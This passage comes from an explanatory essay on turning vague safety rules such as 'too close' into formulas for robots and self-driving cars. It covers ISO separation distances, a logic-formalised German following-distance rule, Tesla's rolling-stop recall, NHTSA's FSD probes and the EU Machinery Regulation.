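- *Zd* and *Zr* allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

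Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.4 seconds. Another ISO standard gives the intrusion distance as 8 × (*s* − 14) millimetres, where *s* is the size of the smallest object the sensor can detect, here 30 mm. All the inputs except the walking speed are invented.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) | 0.80 m |
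| Robot before braking | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| Robot while braking | 1.0 × 0.4 ÷ 2 | 0.20 m |
| Intrusion distance | 8 × (30 − 14) mm | 0.13 m |
| Error in the person's position | assumed | 0.10 m |
| Error in the robot's position | assumed | 0.01 m |
| Total | | 1.34 m |

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* combines the first three terms into

*(v + w) × reaction time + (v/2 + w) × stopping time*,

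where *v* is the robot's speed and *w* the person's. In the example, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 cm, so a faster sensor can save more space than a more precise one.

More than half of the 1.34 m comes from assuming that the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The specification also allows a system to use the person's measured speed. The total falls to 0.54 m if the person stands still throughout and rises to 2.04 m if they run at 3 m/s. A factory that relies on the fixed 1.6 m/s has therefore chosen not to cover runners. That choice also sets a coverage level, but it doesn't require a survey.

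### What the formula leaves out

The formula protects people from being struck. It gives the same distance whether a person is nervous or relaxed, and whether a patient is dressed or using a bedpan. It has no term for a threatening posture, although the CALM participants felt less comfortable when the robot pointed its arms at them. Himmelsbach and colleagues acknowledge that threatening movements can cause psychological harm, but their extension of the formula covers only collisions.

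The omission matters most for slow robots. With the same brakes and sensors, an arm moving at 0.1 m/s could come within about half a metre of a person, which would be too close for nine of the ten people in the earlier example of stopping distances. A hospital could compute the separation distance, fit a comfort distance to patients' reactions, and have the robot keep whichever is larger. If the comfort distance were 0.98 m, the robot would keep the separation distance when its arm moved at 1 m/s and the comfort distance when it moved at 0.1 m/s.

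The factory standard was not written for hospital corridors. The Robot Report says that the revised ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed the previously separate ISO/TS 15066 after nearly eight years of work. The second part of the standard excludes settings where "the public or non-working adults have access" (ISO, 2025). Pandey and colleagues add that factory safety measures do not transfer readily to mobile robots, which share large, open spaces with moving people. A hospital can use the physics behind the standard, but it can't cite compliance as proof that its robot is safe among patients.

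### Putting a learned detector into the formula

A factory can keep the written formula and still use machine learning for one of its inputs. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, used neural networks to locate a person in images from a camera that also measures depth. A robot arm tightened three screws on an engine block while the person worked beside it. When the person came too near, the arm slowed to a speed at which a collision should not cause injury. Because the arm did not have to stop, Bricher and Müller left the stopping distance out of the formula.

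They measured most of the other terms. The robot's own delay added about 5 mm, and its position error was about 1 cm. The learned detector's delay, together with the time the arm took to slow down, let the person move by up to nearly 1.4 m. The best method located body parts to within 15 cm in depth when the person was less than 4 m from the camera, but beyond 5 m the errors could exceed half a metre.

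Even with these margins, the robot completed the task more than 15% faster with the best method than with a standard laser scanner, which cannot tell people from other objects. The method saved up to 35% of the time compared with running the arm at its lowest speed throughout. The experiment involved one person and one task, and Bricher and Müller stress that their system is not certified for use.

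Researchers can directly measure a network's errors in learning where a person is, unlike its errors in learning how close is too close. Bricher and Müller put 25 markers on the person's body and compared the network's estimates with measurements from a motion-capture system.

However, *Zd* allows only for small errors in a detected person's position, so it does not cover someone the detector misses altogether. One of the methods could not identify a human body at all in certain poses. When the software detects no person, it has no distance to compare with the limit, and the arm may keep moving at full speed unless the software is designed to slow it after a missed detection.

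Himmelsbach and colleagues would rely even more on a detector. They propose a smaller distance for driverless factory vehicles than for people, since hitting a vehicle costs only money. They tested thermal cameras that can detect a person up to 4 m away, but clothing and protective equipment hide body heat. If the system mistook a well-covered worker for a vehicle, it would apply the smaller distance and record no violation.

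### "Large enough" on German roads

German traffic law has a distance rule with a vague term much like "too close". *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) translates it as requiring a distance that is generally "large enough" to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Unlike the robot's rule, it states the purpose of the distance, and that is enough to derive a formula.

1. The car ahead is travelling at speed *v₁* and brakes at a rate *b₁*. It covers *v₁²/(2b₁)* before it stops.
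2. The car behind is travelling at speed *v*. Its driver or computer takes *t* seconds to react, during which it covers *vt*. Braking at a rate *b*, it then covers another *v²/(2b)*.
3. The cars do not collide if the second car covers no more than the original gap plus the distance covered by the first. The smallest safe gap is therefore

*d = vt + v²/(2b) − v₁²/(2b₁)*.

Suppose both cars travel at 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s. Lin and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and braking of 6 m/s² for the self-driving car, and require that the car ahead can brake harder. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s², the formula gives 11.1 + 64.3 − 48.2, or about 27 m. If the car ahead travels at only 80 km/h, the distance rises to 45 m.

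Small changes in the assumptions have large effects. For two cars at 100 km/h, the results are:

| Change | Reaction time | Own braking | Braking of the car ahead | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 27 m |
| Slower reaction | 1.0 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 44 m |
| Weaker brakes behind | 0.4 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 59 m |
| Equal brakes | 0.4 s | 6 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 11 m |

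The law doesn't specify these values, so whoever programs the car has to choose them. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a stricter version of the formula, from the RSS safety model, in which the car behind may still be accelerating during its reaction time. With a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, acceleration of 5 m/s² and braking of 6 and 8 m/s², this version gives 48 m, compared with 33 m without the acceleration.

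The paper's braking value was chosen so that the result would roughly match a German rule of thumb, which is to keep a distance in metres of half the speedometer reading, or 50 m at 100 km/h. One input to the physics formula therefore comes from custom. A common American recommendation, to stay three seconds behind, would give 83 m at that speed. A car that keeps 27 m may well be able to stop in time, but the person in the car ahead may still find it far too close.

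### Traffic rules in logic

Once someone has chosen the values, the rule fits into temporal logic. Lin and colleagues write it as

*G(precedes → keeps safe distance)*,

which means that whenever another vehicle is ahead, the gap must be larger than *d*. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports that researchers have used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that the safe-distance condition is correct. Such a proof shows that the cars will not collide if they react and brake as assumed. It can't show that a particular car with worn tyres will manage 6 m/s².

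The word "generally" is harder to formalize than the distance because it allows exceptions, such as for vehicles in a convoy or cars moving off after waiting in traffic. In the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), one team describes how legal experts defined each term of the rule. Because of the exceptions, the team wrote two versions of the rule, one to identify clear compliance and the other to identify clear violations. In a partial version of the second, a short gap counts as a violation only if neither vehicle belongs to a convoy and the speed is above 10 m/s.

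Cases that fall between the two versions stay undecided, as do cases that fall between precedents. A hospital could likewise write one condition for robot passes that are certainly too close and another for those that are certainly acceptable. It would then need examples only for the passes in between.

A program can also use formal rules to check a learned system's decisions. In the system that Lin and colleagues built, a language model ranks possible driving actions, and a separate program checks whether the car can carry them out safely. In one simulation, a car was approaching a junction and the user had asked it to drive faster. The model's two top-ranked actions, which involved changing lanes, would have led to a collision. The third, slowing down in the same lane, would have avoided a collision but still broken the law. The car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking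 abruptly, which another rule forbids unless there is a good reason. The system then used a fail-safe plan to stop the car.

### Fitting the numbers to recorded driving

Engineers could take values from what drivers do instead of assuming them, but drivers often keep less distance than the rules recommend. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared recordings of American drivers with the three-second rule and found they fell about 10% short on average. Lin and colleagues left the traffic rules out of one evaluation because earlier work had shown many of the recorded human drivers broke them.

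Meng and Fan (2025), in *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic*, fitted a set of driving rules to recordings. They wanted to simulate realistic traffic, which has to include both cautious and pushy drivers. They took 11,763 training samples and 5,042 validation samples from NuScenes, a collection of 5.5 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore.

People wrote the form of the rules, which limit a car's speed, its distance from other vehicles, and its position and angle in the lane. A student spent four days labelling whether each driver was staying in lane or changing lanes to the left or right. A program then set the limits separately for each recording so that the driver only just obeyed them, with a robustness score of zero. If the closest one driver came to another car was 4 m and the closest a second driver came was 1.5 m, their minimum distances would be 4 m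 and 1.5 m.

This is the tightest fit described earlier, applied to one demonstration at a time. No driver can break a limit that comes from their own driving, so these limits can't show whether anyone drove badly. That is useful in a simulator, where engineers can make a driver cautious or pushy by changing the numbers. At a simulated roundabout, a car with a top speed of 1 m/s waited until all the others had gone, while a car allowed 6 m/s joined the middle of the queue and kept its place.

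Each recording shows only one of the many things a driver could have done. Meng and Fan therefore used a program to generate alternative paths that obeyed the same limits, and trained a diffusion model, a type of generative neural network, on the enlarged dataset. The table compares their full method with two others in 26 difficult simulated situations.

| Method | Planned paths that obeyed the rules | Runs that ended in a collision |
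|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion model | 17% | 3 of 26 |
| Best earlier method | 70% | 3 of 26 |
| Meng and Fan | 76% | 2 of 26 |

The difference of one collision could easily be chance. The rules in this test were also lenient, because they used the most extreme values in the training data. For distance, that presumably means the smallest gap any driver had left. About a quarter of the planned paths still broke the rules, and Meng and Fan list the lack of guarantees as a limitation.

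They also fitted collision thresholds to 1,000 recorded paths of people who met a robot while walking towards a goal. These thresholds could help simulate people for a hospital robot to practise with, but they would be a poor choice for the robot's own limit because they are based on how close people came to a robot, not how close they wanted it to come.

### Tesla's rolling stop

At an all-way stop, where drivers on every road must stop, many people slow to walking pace and roll through if nobody is coming. In October 2020, Tesla gave some of its cars a "rolling stop" function that did the same. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes how it worked.

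The driver first had to enable the feature in the settings. The car could then enter a junction at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping if it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, it had sufficient visibility, and every road there had a speed limit of 30 mph or less. Otherwise, it came to a complete stop.

Tesla's designers set the 5.6 mph limit rather than having the cars learn it by watching drivers. The report says that the function was "designed to allow" the behaviour and lists its conditions, but does not explain why the designers chose that speed. Some of the conditions use terms as vague as "too close", such as "relevant", "near" and "sufficient visibility".

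Tesla discussed the function with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on 20 January to disable it. The function had been in use for 15 months. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla made the change through a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function, but NHTSA listed failing to stop at a stop sign as a safety risk.

In this case, an explicit rule allowed something it should not have. Because people had written the exception down, the regulator could discuss its conditions with Tesla, and Tesla could remove it without retraining anything. If a neural network had learned the same exception from recordings, engineers would have had to test the car at empty junctions to find it, then change the training data or add a rule that overrode the network.

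Even a rule to stop needs a speed threshold, because speed sensors are never exact. Lin and colleagues allow for measurement error by counting a car as standing still if its measured speed is at most 0.1 m/s. Tesla's limit was 2.5 m/s, 25 times as high, which goes beyond measurement error and changes what the law requires.

In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) translated a similar British rule into logic without any learning. The Highway Code requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. The first part leaves little to interpret, but "safe gap" is another open term that examples could help to define. The Code also marks legal duties with "MUST" to distinguish them from advice, such as taking extra care. Recordings of drivers contain no such marks, so a program that learns only from behaviour can't identify which departures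 from the Code are offences.

### Whether cars have copied unlawful habits

Tesla has since moved much of the driving in its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software to neural networks trained on recordings of human drivers. Such a network could learn to roll through stop signs even if no designer wanted it to. Investigators have recently found many traffic violations by cars using FSD, but they have not established that the software learned them from human drivers.

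In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million vehicles. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. Most involved cars that drove through red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic, and some cars had apparently stopped fully at the red light before driving on. Drivers don't commonly do these things, so imitating human drivers seems unlikely to explain most of the incidents. By December, NHTSA had received 62 complaints.

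A September 2026 test in Belgium looks more like a case of a car imitating human drivers, many of whom speed and overtake cyclists illegally. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, reports that a road-safety group found Full Self-Driving speeding in most of the 30 km/h zones the group tested around Brussels. The car also tried to overtake cyclists where this was illegal. But the headline of Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) points to a different explanation for the speeding, since a car that mistakes a 30 sign for a 50 will speed even if it hasn't learned to do so from human drivers.

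The car's records could help separate these explanations. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asks Tesla what the software perceived before each crash, whether this was accurate, and what the car planned to do. If a car had correctly read a 30 km/h sign and still planned to drive at 40, misreading could not be the reason. Engineers could then test whether it had copied human drivers by retraining the network without recordings of speeding and checking whether it still sped. In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla what caused the violations, but does not suggest any causes.

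### European rules for safety components that learn

The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 regulates the safety of machines, including industrial robots. *The future of robotic disassembly* lists it among the main safety rules for robots. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces the directive from January 2027. As adopted, it requires manufacturers to have an independent body assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, instead of certifying these components themselves.

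The regulation also prohibits control systems whose behaviour evolves from making a machine act outside its defined task and range of movement. These systems must record data about safety-related decisions, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Where people and machines share a space, designers must consider psychological stress as well as dangerous contact. The regulation thus covers some factors missing from the separation formula, but it does not specify a distance at which stress becomes unacceptable.

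How these rules apply to a learned minimum distance depends on its purpose and on whether it keeps changing. If a hospital robot adjusted its collision distance every night using the day's recordings, the special rules would very likely apply. If engineers fitted the distance once and then froze it, it is less clear that its behaviour is "self-evolving". A distance that only keeps patients comfortable may not count as a safety function. If it doesn't, the hospital could keep adjusting it without an independent assessment, as long as the robot never came closer than its collision distance.
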